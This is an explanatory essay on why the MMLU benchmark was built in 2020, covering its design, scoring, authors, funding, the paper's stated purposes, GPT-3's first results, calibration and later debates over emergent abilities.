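# Why MMLU was built in 2020, and what AI safety had to do with it

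## The test, its authors and the state of language-model testing in 2020

MMLU, short for Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding, is a multiple-choice test for AI language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, released it with six co-authors on 7 September 2020. The test covers 57 subjects, from elementary arithmetic to professional law, and became one of the tests AI developers most often cited when announcing a new model. By mid-2024 the best models answered about 88% of the questions correctly, and developers have since largely moved on to harder tests.

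Hendrycks later founded the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that, as TIME reported in 2023, published a widely signed statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Whether MMLU was a safety project from the start depends mostly on what he and his co-authors wrote and did during a few months of 2020, rather than on his later career.

### What the test contains and how it works

The test has 15,908 questions, each with four options and one correct answer. Graduate and undergraduate students gathered them by hand from free online sources. Many are practice questions for real exams, such as the US medical licensing examination. Most of the subjects are standard school or university subjects, but a few are less obvious: Human Aging, Prehistory, Public Relations, and a Miscellaneous category that includes agriculture and pop culture.

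The authors split the questions into three sets. The development set has five questions per subject, which supply solved examples for a model's prompt. The validation set has 1,540 questions, which researchers can use to tune their settings. The remaining 14,000 or so questions form the test set, and only these count toward the score.

One question in the International Law subject is about the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations human-rights treaty. The model has to decide whether a state could now make a reservation to the way the treaty defines torture. A reservation is a declaration by a state that it does not accept some part of a treaty. Option A allows the reservation if the state's own law defines torture differently, and D allows it because states have a general right to make reservations. B rules it out because it contravenes the object and purpose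 of the treaty, and C rules it out because the treaty's definition is consistent with customary international law. The answer is B. Someone who knows only that torture is bad can eliminate A and D, but needs to know some law to choose between B and C.

A model receives all this as plain text. The researcher writes a line announcing multiple-choice questions about international law, adds the five development questions with their answers, then adds the new question with its options and stops where the answer should come. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so the researcher compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D and takes the most probable as the model's choice. The model writes no explanation, and there is no partial credit. If B is correct, a model that gives B a probability of 0.41 and each of the others less gets the full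 mark.

Guessing yields 25% on average, and a given score above that is stronger evidence of knowledge when there are more questions. In a subject with 100 questions, guessing produces a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 100), or about 4.3 percentage points, so a score of 30% is weak evidence of knowledge. Over 14,000 questions, the standard deviation is less than 0.4 points, so an overall score of 30% is far above what guessing would produce.

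Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors used human exam results to set the top of the scale. In a September 2024 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, he said they estimated the score of a test taker at the 95th percentile in each subject, then combined the estimates to get about 90%. That figure combines the results of different people, such as strong bar candidates for law and strong calculus students for calculus. He recalled that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, scored between 30 and 40%.

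### Tests that wore out

MMLU was released when language tests were quickly becoming too easy for the best models. In 2018, researchers at New York University and elsewhere released GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or whether a film review is favorable. Models beat the human baseline within a year. SuperGLUE, released in 2019, used harder tasks, but about a year later the best model nearly matched human performance. Tests like these are called benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Researchers say a benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them.

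Other groups had tested common sense instead. HellaSwag, from 2019, requires a model to pick the sensible continuation of a short description, and PIQA, from the same year, covers the physical behavior of everyday things. Scores on these were rising quickly too.

Much of the improvement came from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution that BERT, an influential model of 2018, trained on a few gigabytes of text, and that its successor RoBERTa, with a fairly similar design, trained on about ten times as much. Researchers would then usually fine-tune the model, training it further on the labeled examples that came with each benchmark. Fine-tuning made the results harder to interpret, because if the people who wrote the questions had habits, such as a certain way of phrasing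 wrong answers, the model could learn those habits and do well on test questions by the same writers.

In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It could often do a new task with only a handful of solved examples in the prompt and no further training. Testing a model this way is called few-shot evaluation, and "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, used it to test GPT-3. Most earlier benchmarks came with a large bank of training questions, but MMLU provides little training material beyond five examples per subject. The paper defends this choice with the example of law. Fewer than 5,000 practice questions exist for the multistate bar exam, while a single American legal encyclopedia runs to 164 volumes, so it is implausible that anyone could learn all of the law from the practice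 questions. A model would have to learn most of its law in pretraining, and the exam would measure how much it had learned.

A model trained on the web may already have seen the questions in a test copied from the web. To check GPT-3 for this, Hendrycks and his co-authors compared how predictable the wording of the questions was to the model in each subject with how often it answered correctly. Memorized text is highly predictable, so if GPT-3 had memorized the questions along with their answers, it should have scored higher in subjects with more predictable questions. Instead, the correlation was negative, at −0.43 without solved examples in the prompt and −0.56 with them. This is decent evidence against word-for-word memorization on a large scale. It doesn't show how much GPT-3's performance depended on closely related text, which the researchers accepted it had been trained on through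 Wikipedia.

Copying questions also brought in mistakes from their sources. In 2024, a team checked 5,700 of the questions by hand and estimated that 6.5% of the test's questions contain an error. In Virology, it flagged 57% of the questions. Some of the answers marked correct are wrong, so a model would have to give those wrong answers to get a perfect score.

### The authors

Four of the seven authors gave Berkeley as their affiliation: Hendrycks, Andy Zou, Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt. Song and Steinhardt were Hendrycks's doctoral advisers. Collin Burns was at Columbia University, Steven Basart at the University of Chicago (where Hendrycks had earned his first degree) and Mantas Mazeika at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Several of them had already worked together on how models fail on unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Mazeika had co-written a 2019 paper on training models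 to be less confident about inputs unlike their training data. The same year, Hendrycks, Basart, Song, Steinhardt and another colleague had collected unaltered photographs that image classifiers get wrong.

The events around the release run as follows:

- August 2020: five of the seven, with two other researchers, publish the ETHICS dataset, a collection of moral judgments from which part of MMLU is drawn.
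- 7 September 2020: the seven authors release MMLU and its paper.
- January 2021: ICLR 2021, a major machine-learning conference, accepts both papers.
- 12 January 2021: the authors post a revised version of the MMLU paper.

Hendrycks left the clearest record of an interest in safety before the test, though part of it consists of his own later recollections. He told The Cognitive Revolution that during his first research internship, in 2016, he wanted to write one ordinary paper before he turned to safety, "just to show I can learn the ropes." The paper introduced the GELU, an activation function, which is a formula that a neural network applies to each signal passing through it. The usual choice at the time, the ReLU, leaves positive inputs alone and turns negative ones into zero, with a sharp corner where the two meet. The GELU rounds off that corner by multiplying an input x by Φ(x), the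 probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. It was a capabilities result, meaning that it made AI systems better at what they do. Networks tended to work better with the GELU, and developers built it into many of the large language models that followed.

Hendrycks says he has worked on safety since then. The publication record is consistent with at least the order of events, because later in 2016 he and Kevin Gimpel, his GELU co-author, proposed a baseline method for detecting inputs that a model was not trained to handle. Hendrycks has also credited 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group with roots in the effective altruism movement, with influencing his choice of field, and has named Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as another influence. His account may well be right, but it explains why he entered the field and is only weak evidence of why he built MMLU four years later.

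The firmer evidence dates from May 2020, the month GPT-3 appeared, when Hendrycks joined the new class of the *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, picked ten doctoral students from more than 380 applicants and expected to spend about $2.3 million on them over five years, under its program on potential risks from advanced AI. One of the criteria was an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of research. Open Philanthropy's profile of Hendrycks described his goal as working out the components that safe AI requires. It also mentioned tasks he was constructing to measure a model's alignment with human values. Alignment is the work of making an AI system act in accordance with human values or intentions. The mention of these tasks fits the ETHICS dataset well, and much better than it fits a 57-subject exam, even one with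 two subjects on morality.

A list of accepted ICLR papers from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) supports the same conclusion. CHAI, which researches how to keep AI systems beneficial to people, presented both MMLU and the ETHICS paper as work by its own researchers, but did not say which authors it meant.

### What would count as a safety motive

A motive for building MMLU counts as a safety motive if it rests on expecting the test to reduce harm from AI. Wanting to know how good the models are is not enough, since a company hoping to sell them wants to know that too. The best evidence would be a statement from 2020 in which an author names a harm and connects the test to it, for example by describing the test as a way of exposing a weakness that could hurt people or providing a warning that models are becoming powerful. Design choices can also count if they would be odd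 in a test built only to rank models. Recollections from years later deserve less weight, because by then the author knows what became of the test and may be under pressure to tell a story that fits a public role.

Funding falls well short of this standard, as the fellowship shows. Open Philanthropy gave its fellows a "broad mandate" to decide which research would be most valuable, so it was backing people rather than commissioning projects. Hendrycks's classmates included Dami Choi, who was interested in making neural networks faster to train, and Cody Coleman, who worked on reducing the cost of producing state-of-the-art models. Either might have had a safety argument for the work, but the grant is not evidence of one. If it were, cheaper, faster AI training would count as safety research because of who paid for it. The same goes for MMLU, which also acknowledged two sources of money from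 the National Science Foundation, the US government's general funder of basic science.

Affiliation is similarly weak evidence, because CHAI listed papers by its people whatever the papers were for. The acknowledgments do not settle much either. Hendrycks and his co-authors thanked Jan Leike and David Krueger, both known for work on alignment, but also Oyvind Tafjord, who had helped build a system to pass school science exams. A draft about exams for language models would have interested all three.

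Still, this background makes a safety motive likelier than it would be for seven authors picked at random from the conference program, because Hendrycks, the lead author, was being paid that summer to think about what AI might do to the world. His later account of his research gives some reason to doubt that he had this in mind when he assembled the test. In his doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning Safety* (2022), he sorted his research into reliability and alignment. The ETHICS paper appears under alignment, but MMLU has no chapter under either heading. That alone would mean little, since several of his best-known robustness projects have no chapter either. However, he described those projects in the introduction, where he surveyed his safety work more widely, and he did not mention MMLU there.

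## The purposes stated in the 2020 paper

The best evidence of what MMLU's seven authors wanted is the paper they released with the test, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020). It never lists their purposes in one place, but four appear in the text: to measure what models had learned in pretraining, to give the field a lasting target, to find where models were weak, and to test their knowledge of law and morality. Only the last sounds much like safety, and it takes up little of the paper.

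### Measuring what models had read

By 2020, developers were training language models on all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites. This exposed the models to a lot of specialized material, little of which existing tests covered. Other researchers had found in 2019 that models retain enough facts to serve as a kind of database, but Hendrycks and colleagues said nobody had measured that knowledge comprehensively across real subjects. They called it an open question how well models could learn and apply knowledge from many fields.

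Hendrycks and colleagues chose subjects that people have to study, because the common-sense tests of the time covered abilities that "almost every child has." They compared few-shot evaluation to human schooling, where people learn a subject mostly by reading and listening and then sit an exam. Machine-learning researchers had usually drawn training and test questions from the same pool. The authors proposed that the field stop doing this, and expected that it would as models got better at learning from text.

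MMLU used multiple-choice questions because they were easy to score. Some researchers wanted to judge models by the text they write, but free text is hard to grade and had no standard metric.

This argument does not depend on AI being dangerous. A reader could turn it into a safety argument by adding the premise that people need to know how capable AI systems are in order to prepare for them, but the paper does not include that premise.

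### A goalpost and a search for blind spots

Hendrycks and colleagues thought the test was likely to be "an enduring and informative goalpost." They wrote that a model would have to be well-rounded, know a great deal about the world and solve problems at an expert level to do well. They had reason to emphasize durability because models had saturated GLUE and SuperGLUE in about a year each.

They also had a reason to think that larger models alone might not be enough to solve the test, though they left open whether scaling would solve it. Research on scaling at the time indicated that a model ten times larger needed about five times as much data, and people have written far less about obscure branches of knowledge than about everyday life. The data might run out before the models mastered the obscure subjects.

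That is about as close as they came to predicting the models' progress. They had scores for four sizes of GPT-3, but they didn't use them to project future progress or say when they expected any particular score. The main text of the published version does not give forecasting as a purpose. The forecasting contests that used the test came later.

It is also slightly odd for a safety project to set a goalpost without comment, because researchers aim at goalposts, and a model that reached expert level in all 57 subjects would be far more capable in general than GPT-3. Someone worried about rapid progress might still want the test to measure how far models had advanced, but would have some reason to mention the trade-off. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't mention it, and were concerned with models that knew too little.

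The same concern motivated the search for blind spots. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" describes the test's range of subjects as ideal for finding them. Every subject has at least 100 test questions, more than most exams for people. Some subjects come at several levels, so a researcher can see at which level a model starts to fail. Psychology, for example, has a high school version based on Advanced Placement exams and a professional version based on the licensing exam for psychologists.

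A company selling a model would also want to find its blind spots, so looking for them is not in itself a safety purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly treated weaknesses as problems for researchers to solve. Their reasons for including particular subjects were also about improving models. They expected psychology to help models understand people, and thought statistics on world poverty might help models form an accurate picture of the world.

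Security Studies is the most telling case because it covers terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The authors included it as an example of a "more esoteric" topic, to find the limits of what models learn in pretraining. The test also includes Virology and Computer Security, but the paper doesn't discuss what a model that knew a lot about viruses or malware might help someone do. If the authors had built the test to warn people about dangerous knowledge, this would have been the obvious place to mention that danger.

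### Law, morality and trust

Four sentences in the main text come closest to stating a safety motive.

| Where it appears | What Hendrycks and colleagues claim | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Future models will need to understand law and ethics well | 27 words |
| Description of the humanities subjects | Models need legal understanding so that rules can constrain them | 21 words |
| Results on calibration | People should not trust a model whose confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy | 28 words |
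| Discussion of limitations | High scores on law and moral scenarios are crucial for alignment | 28 words, without the citation |

The authors call legal understanding a necessary capability "to constrain open-world machine learning models." An open-world model is, roughly, one that operates outside a controlled setting and meets situations its designers did not list in advance. The authors didn't spell out the argument, but it seems to rest on a comparison with how societies govern people. Designers can't write a specific instruction for every situation. Societies can't do this for people either, so they rely partly on laws, which are general rules that each person has to apply to the case at hand. A model can only follow such rules if it understands them. A law exam therefore measures something that a law-abiding model would need, although a model could pass the exam and still break the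 law.

This is a safety argument about how to constrain AI systems, but it is a single sentence in a paragraph on why the humanities are difficult. The paragraph then moves on to logical fallacies and famous philosophical arguments.

The sentence on alignment is more direct. After noting that models are poor at predicting what people approve and disapprove of, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that high performance on Professional Law and Moral Scenarios is crucial if future systems are to be aligned with human values. They concluded that researchers should make a special effort to raise accuracy on these two tasks. In support they cited their own ETHICS paper, published the month before, and gave no further argument. (Whether a model that knows more about morality is any safer is a separate and harder question.)

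Of everything in the paper, this sentence comes closest to establishing a safety motive. It connects the test to alignment, and it dates from the right period. But it doesn't say what harm an unaligned model might cause, and it covers only two of the 57 tasks. Even if one also counts related subjects, such as Jurisprudence and Moral Disputes, it can explain only why the test includes law and morality. It can't explain the inclusion of astronomy, marketing and world religions, since anyone who cared only about alignment could have stopped at the ETHICS dataset.

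Law is the only subject in which the authors describe trying to train a better model themselves. They collected about 2,000 more law questions and fine-tuned RoBERTa on them, then tried again after first training the model on about 1.6 million summaries of legal cases. The extra training raised accuracy by only about three percentage points. They offered this as an illustration of how hard the models' weaknesses might be to fix, and did not connect it to safety. Law was a convenient choice for the experiment because Harvard's law library supplied an enormous collection of case law.

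The warning about trust concerns calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence each, about 80 of them are correct. Hendrycks and colleagues described GPT-3's poor calibration as worrying, and a confidently wrong model could hurt someone. But calibration was a standard topic in machine learning by 2020, and anyone who uses a model's predictions has a reason to care about it, even if they have never thought about AI risk. It also had little influence on the test's design, because calibration can be checked on a multiple-choice exam about any subject, as long as the model assigns a probability to each option.

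### How much of the paper this fills

The four sentences total a little over 100 words, or about 3% of the text from the abstract to the conclusion, which is somewhat under 4,000 words without figures and tables. A broader count that includes the rest of the paragraph on calibration and every criticism of the models' performance in law and morality, including the one in the abstract, brings the share to about a tenth.

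A search for particular words gives a starker result:

- "Safety" does not appear.
- "Risk" appears only in sample questions. In one, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a sign telling trespassers to proceed at their own risk, and another asks about the risk of heart disease in diabetics.
- "Catastrophic" appears once, in an astronomy question about whether a collision destroyed a planet where the asteroid belt now lies.
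- "Forecasting" appears once, in a list of the topics that the Econometrics questions cover.

"Harm" also appears only in the salesman question, where the possible answers depend on whether the homeowner meant to harm intruders when he buried explosives in the driveway.

Word searches can mislead, since people can discuss a danger without using any of these words, and the authors came close to doing so in the sentence about alignment. Still, it would be hard to write a paper meant mainly to reduce the risks of AI without ever using the word "risk" about AI.

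### Versions, labels and readers

Hendrycks posted *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers before or alongside formal publication. A second version followed two weeks later, and the final revision in January 2021. Because the final text is from 2021, the sentences about safety could in principle have been added late, which would make them weaker evidence of why the authors built the test.

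Two slightly different texts of the paper exist, and both give the same purposes for the test. The conference text, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2021), thanks six people for comments and includes extra analyses of how question length and formatting affect the results. The other text lacks these analyses and thanks only five people, leaving out Oyvind Tafjord, so it is probably older. It already has the sentence on alignment and the warning about uncalibrated models. The remaining differences are technical or minor. For instance, the conclusion in the probably older text is that models "still do not excel at any individual task," while in the conference text it is that they "rarely excel" at one.

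The paper's primary category on arXiv is Computers and Society, which covers the social, ethical and legal sides of computing. Papers about testing language models more often go under Computation and Language. The choice is weak evidence that the authors saw the test as socially relevant, because the category covers education as well as ethics, and a test built from exam questions could belong there for either reason. Hendrycks and colleagues list only two keywords on the conference's page for the paper, "few-shot" and "multitask," and both describe the method.

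The acknowledgments include Jan Leike, David Krueger and Girish Sastry. Leike also co-wrote another paper on CHAI's list for the same conference, about how to compare reward functions, the formulas that score how well a learning system is doing. He was evidently close to the Berkeley researchers who worked on alignment. Sastry co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, and GPT-3 was the main model tested, which would readily explain his inclusion without any connection to safety. The acknowledgments don't record what any of these readers said about the draft, and a comment from an alignment researcher could just as well have been about statistics.

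The technology outlet Synced covered the test on 9 September, two days after its release, under the headline *New Multitask Benchmark Suggests Even the Best Language Models Don't Have a Clue*. The reporter, Fangyu Cai, concluded that language models don't understand much. Cai mentioned the poor results in law and morality and quoted the authors' worry about GPT-3's confidence, which confirms that both were in the first version of the paper. Cai also repeated a comparison by Julian Togelius, an AI researcher at New York University, between GPT-3 and a clever student trying to bluff through an exam without having done the reading. The article did not mention alignment or AI risk.

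Synced concluded from the paper that models were less impressive than they looked. One article can't show how the whole field took the paper, but it is a reasonable guide to what an interested outsider would have taken from it. A reader who accepted Synced's conclusion would probably have come away less worried about powerful AI.

### The case for an ordinary benchmark paper

On this evidence alone, the paper looks like ordinary research in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. On this reading, seven researchers built a new kind of test because the popular benchmarks had become too easy for models and GPT-3 had just made such a test possible.

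This explains why the introduction opens with GLUE and SuperGLUE, why the paper spends so long on pretraining and few-shot evaluation, and why it aims for a test that would last. It also accounts for the suggestion of a future "Turk Test," in which models would do Mechanical Turk tasks, including ones that involve images. Even the number of subjects fits. The paper points out that 57 is also the number of Atari games in a well-known set for testing AI systems, a detail that would mainly interest machine-learning researchers.

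The near silence on safety in the MMLU paper is decent evidence, though not proof, that safety was not its main purpose. Reviewers in 2020 might have found talk of dangerous AI speculative, which would have given authors with safety in mind a reason to leave it out. That explanation is plausible in general but fits these authors badly. Five of the seven had just published "Aligning AI With Shared Human Values," which they submitted to the same conference and which was accepted, so they were clearly willing to put alignment in a title when they thought a paper was about alignment. The explanation still has some force, because nobody could describe a dataset of moral judgments without explaining why an AI system should have them, whereas a general exam needs no such explanation.

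The ordinary reading explains the attention to law and morality less well. Part of that attention could come from reuse. The authors already had a new dataset of moral scenarios, it suited a test that was supposed to cover everything, and researchers like to cite their own work. In a later copy of the README, the file that introduces the test's code and data, Hendrycks and colleagues ask users to cite the ETHICS dataset along with the test.

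But reuse doesn't explain why some of GPT-3's failures troubled the authors more than others. In the introduction, they name its weaknesses in calculation and in law and morality, then single out the latter as "particularly concerning." The scores alone gave them no reason to rank the two that way, since nine of GPT-3's ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. If they had cared only about making a harder benchmark or more competent models, the arithmetic should have bothered them at least as much. The reason they gave was that future models would need to understand law and morality, and in the discussion they tied this to alignment.

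## What the first results showed about uneven competence

Hendrycks and his co-authors knew about these failures because they had run the test on several models before releasing it. Their analysis centers on GPT-3, which OpenAI offered in four sizes (2.7, 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters), and UnifiedQA, which another group had made by fine-tuning Google's T5 model on existing question-answering datasets. UnifiedQA writes its answers as text, so they counted the option that shared the most tokens with that text as its choice. They didn't train either model on MMLU questions, though GPT-3's prompts included solved examples.

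### Scores between chance and expert level

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* gives these percentages of correct answers, with up to five solved examples in each of GPT-3's prompts:

| Model | Parameters | Humanities | Social science | STEM | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | n/a | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3 Small | 2.7 billion | 24.4 | 30.9 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 25.9 |
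| GPT-3 Medium | 6.7 billion | 26.1 | 21.6 | 25.6 | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| GPT-3 Large | 13 billion | 27.1 | 25.6 | 24.3 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 X-Large | 175 billion | 40.8 | 50.4 | 36.7 | 48.8 | 43.9 |
| UnifiedQA | 11 billion | 45.6 | 56.6 | 40.2 | 54.6 | 48.9 |

The three smaller GPT-3 models did about as well as guessing. The largest answered 43.9% of the questions correctly when its prompt included solved examples, and 37.7% when it didn't. UnifiedQA scored five points higher than GPT-3's best result with about a sixteenth of the parameters, and "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" concluded that both fine-tuning and model size improve performance.

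Even without examples in its prompt, the largest GPT-3 model outscored Mechanical Turk workers without special expertise, who scored 34.5%. The paper's abstract reports that GPT-3 beat chance by almost 20 percentage points, but stresses that even the best models fell well short of experts in every subject. The authors estimated experts' overall accuracy at 89.8%.

That estimate is less precise than its decimal place suggests. It is based on the scores of test takers at the 95th percentile, but the authors could find those scores for only some exams. On the US medical licensing examination, which supplied the Professional Medicine questions, the score was about 87%. Where they had no such figure, they made an "educated guess." They probably had to guess often, since subjects like Prehistory and Miscellaneous have no standard exam with published percentiles. They report only the medical figure,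 so a reader can't tell how much of the average is guesswork.

The expert level of 89.8% is an estimate, but its uncertainty hardly matters for GPT-3. Chance is 25%, so the distance from chance to expert level is 64.8 points. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, which covers 18.9 of those points, or 29%. UnifiedQA covered 37% and the crowd workers 15%. If the true expert level were 85%, GPT-3's share would be about 32%, and if it were 95%, 27%. The uncertainty matters much more for a model that scores 88%, which could be above or below expert level depending on who made the estimate.

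### Strong subjects and weak ones

"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" describes the models' performance as lopsided, which the averages don't show. GPT-3 scored 69% in US Foreign Policy but 26% in College Chemistry. UnifiedQA did best in Marketing, at 82.5%. Most of GPT-3's worst subjects involved calculation, and it also did badly in law and on moral scenarios.

Some of this unevenness is luck. In a subject with 100 questions, a score of p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/100), which is 4.6 points at 69% and 4.4 points at 26%. The standard error of the difference between those two scores is √(4.6² + 4.4²), or 6.4 points. The actual difference is 43 points, nearly seven times as large.

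GPT-3's competence was uneven across subjects, though comparing its best subject with its worst exaggerates the spread, because with 57 subjects some will score high or low by chance. If GPT-3 had been equally good at everything, and every subject had 100 questions, its scores would have run only from about 33% to 55%.

The paper's other comparisons are less reliable. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" says that GPT-3 learns subjects in a "pedagogically unusual order," because the model scored 47.4% in College Medicine and 35.0% in College Mathematics but only 29.9% in Elementary Mathematics. With 100 questions in each subject, the gap between medicine and elementary mathematics is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. The gap between the two mathematics subjects is 5.1 points, with a standard error of 6.6, so it could easily be chance and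 is weak evidence that GPT-3 was better at college mathematics than at elementary mathematics.

To explain GPT-3's trouble with calculation, "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" distinguishes declarative knowledge (knowing a fact or rule) from procedural knowledge (being able to carry it out). American schoolchildren learn the order of operations as PEMDAS: parentheses, exponents, multiplication, division, addition, subtraction. GPT-3 correctly completed this list when given the beginning of a sentence about PEMDAS, but when given (1 + 1) × 2 =, it answered 3, the result of ignoring the parentheses and multiplying first. The paper offers the explanation as speculation, and a single prompt illustrates it but does not test it.

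Uneven performance could matter for safety because people judge competence by which skills usually go together in humans. A person who can answer college medical questions can almost certainly do arithmetic, so a hospital wouldn't check whether a doctor can multiply before letting them calculate doses. Assuming the same of GPT-3 would have been dangerous. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" makes only part of this argument. It says that GPT-3 acquires knowledge "quite unlike humans" and that the test could help researchers find the model's shortcomings, but it doesn't describe anyone being harmed by an unnoticed weakness.

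More recent studies also find uneven abilities. *ReLE* (2026) tested Chinese language models along 22 dimensions and found that a model's performance in one domain, such as language, was a poor guide to its performance in another, such as reasoning. Some of this unevenness came from training. Specialized agent models beat general commercial ones at using software tools, 74.8 to 62.4, partly because their developers had trained them on the benchmark's exact format. The general models lost points for wordy answers, or for not calling a tool in the required format, even when they reasoned better.

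Models with similar overall ability can also differ greatly in specific skills. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) examined models that grade other models' answers. The graders differed by up to 79.9 points on a measure of sensitivity to factual errors but by only 14.1 on one about omissions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are similar in broad capability, differed sharply on answers that claimed too much. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) varied the wording of questions and found that models with nearly the same accuracy could differ in how reliably they answered.

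Hendrycks has come to see lopsidedness as less peculiar to machines. In 2024, he told The Cognitive Revolution that human abilities are lopsided too, since people are good at reading one another but bad at arithmetic, which ought to be easier. He also said that when he and his colleagues compared open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), performance on various benchmarks had a correlation of roughly 95% with the computing power used in training. This is compatible with uneven competence, because more computing power can raise nearly all of a model's scores and still leave some far behind others.

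### Confidence and accuracy

Users could work around a model's weak subjects if they knew which ones they were, and they might be able to tell from the model's confidence. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore checked GPT-3's calibration by comparing its average confidence in each subject with its accuracy. With no solved examples in the prompt, confidence and accuracy differed by as much as 24 percentage points, and their correlation across subjects was 0.63. With examples, the largest gap fell to 14 points and the correlation rose to 0.81.

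An average can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model answers 50 questions with 90% confidence and 50 with 50% confidence, and gets 70% of each group right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 70%, so the gap between them is zero. But the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points on the first group and underconfident by 20 on the second.

The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error catches this. In its usual form, a researcher sorts a model's n answers into groups by confidence. If group b has n_b answers with average confidence c_b and accuracy a_b, then

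RMS calibration error = √( Σ (n_b / n) × (a_b − c_b)² ).

Root mean square calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If the gap is 20 points in each half of a model's answers, the error is √(0.5 × 20² + 0.5 × 20²), or 20 points. GPT-3's calibration error in Elementary Mathematics, without solved examples, was 19.4%. If its confidence had matched its accuracy, users could have accepted its confident answers and checked the others.

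The 24-point gap without examples is too large to be luck, but the 14-point gap with examples is less convincing. Even a perfectly calibrated model's confidence would differ from its accuracy by a few points in each subject, and across 57 subjects of 100 questions each, the largest gap would typically be about 12 points. Examples may therefore have improved calibration more than the two maximum gaps suggest.

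GPT-3 also made some mistakes with high confidence. Asked how many chromosomes all human somatic cells (ordinary body cells) contain, it chose 23, with 97.5% confidence. The right answer is 46, in 23 pairs. Many of its other confident mistakes were also correct answers to slightly different questions. Such errors are harder to spot than nonsense, and a rule of accepting only answers with at least 95% confidence would have let the chromosome answer through.

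Outside law and morality, the only danger that "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" points out in these results is misplaced trust, and the paper makes no claim about severe harm.

### The jump with model size

GPT-3's MMLU score barely changed between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, then rose by 18 points at 175 billion. On HellaSwag and SuperGLUE, small models already scored well above chance, and scores rose more steadily with size. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" presented this pattern as evidence that real progress on its test had only just become possible, not as a warning.

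Others later treated such jumps as a safety concern. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) traces the safety argument to a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues, who argued that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as developers build larger models. If so, a developer who finds nothing alarming in a small model learns little about a larger one.

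*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses MMLU as one of its examples. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In its comparison of GPT-3 with DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations did no better than chance on MMLU, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. The paper takes its general definition of emergence from a 2022 piece by Jacob Steinhardt, one of MMLU's seven authors. So at least one of the seven became interested in sudden change, though two years after the test came out.

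The 2020 scores don't show how suddenly GPT-3 improved with size. The largest model had more than 13 times as many parameters as the next largest, and scores could have risen steadily or jumped between those sizes. UnifiedQA improved more gradually. Its smallest version, with 60 million parameters, scored about 29.3%, while the versions with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters scored 43.7% and 48.9%. There was evidently no fixed size below which a model had to fail the test.

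*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that sudden jumps in ability come from the researcher's choice of metric rather than from the models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simple version of the mechanism. Suppose a model's underlying score z rises steadily with its size s, as in z = a log s + b, but researchers count a success only when z passes a threshold. The recorded result then flips from failure to success even though z rose steadily.

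Every MMLU question has such a threshold. If a model raises its probability for the right option from 0.15 to 0.30 while a wrong option stays at 0.35, it gets no credit. A slight further improvement earns full credit. But the 14,000 questions should flip from wrong to right at different model sizes, which would blur the jumps into a smooth curve. Wei and colleagues had already called the lack of partial credit an incomplete explanation at best, since they saw jumps on multiple-choice tasks too.

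Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the metric explanation on MMLU itself. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. They tracked pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rather than model size. All three models stayed near 25% on MMLU until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores climbed.

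They then replaced accuracy with two metrics that have no threshold. One was the probability that a model gives the correct option, which showed the same turning point. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all four options, so lower is better. It also improved faster past the turning point, but it had already been improving before then. That earlier improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the models had learned any answers. A model that puts all its confidence in random guesses has an average Brier score of 1.5, and it can halve that to 0.75 just by giving each option a probability of 25%.

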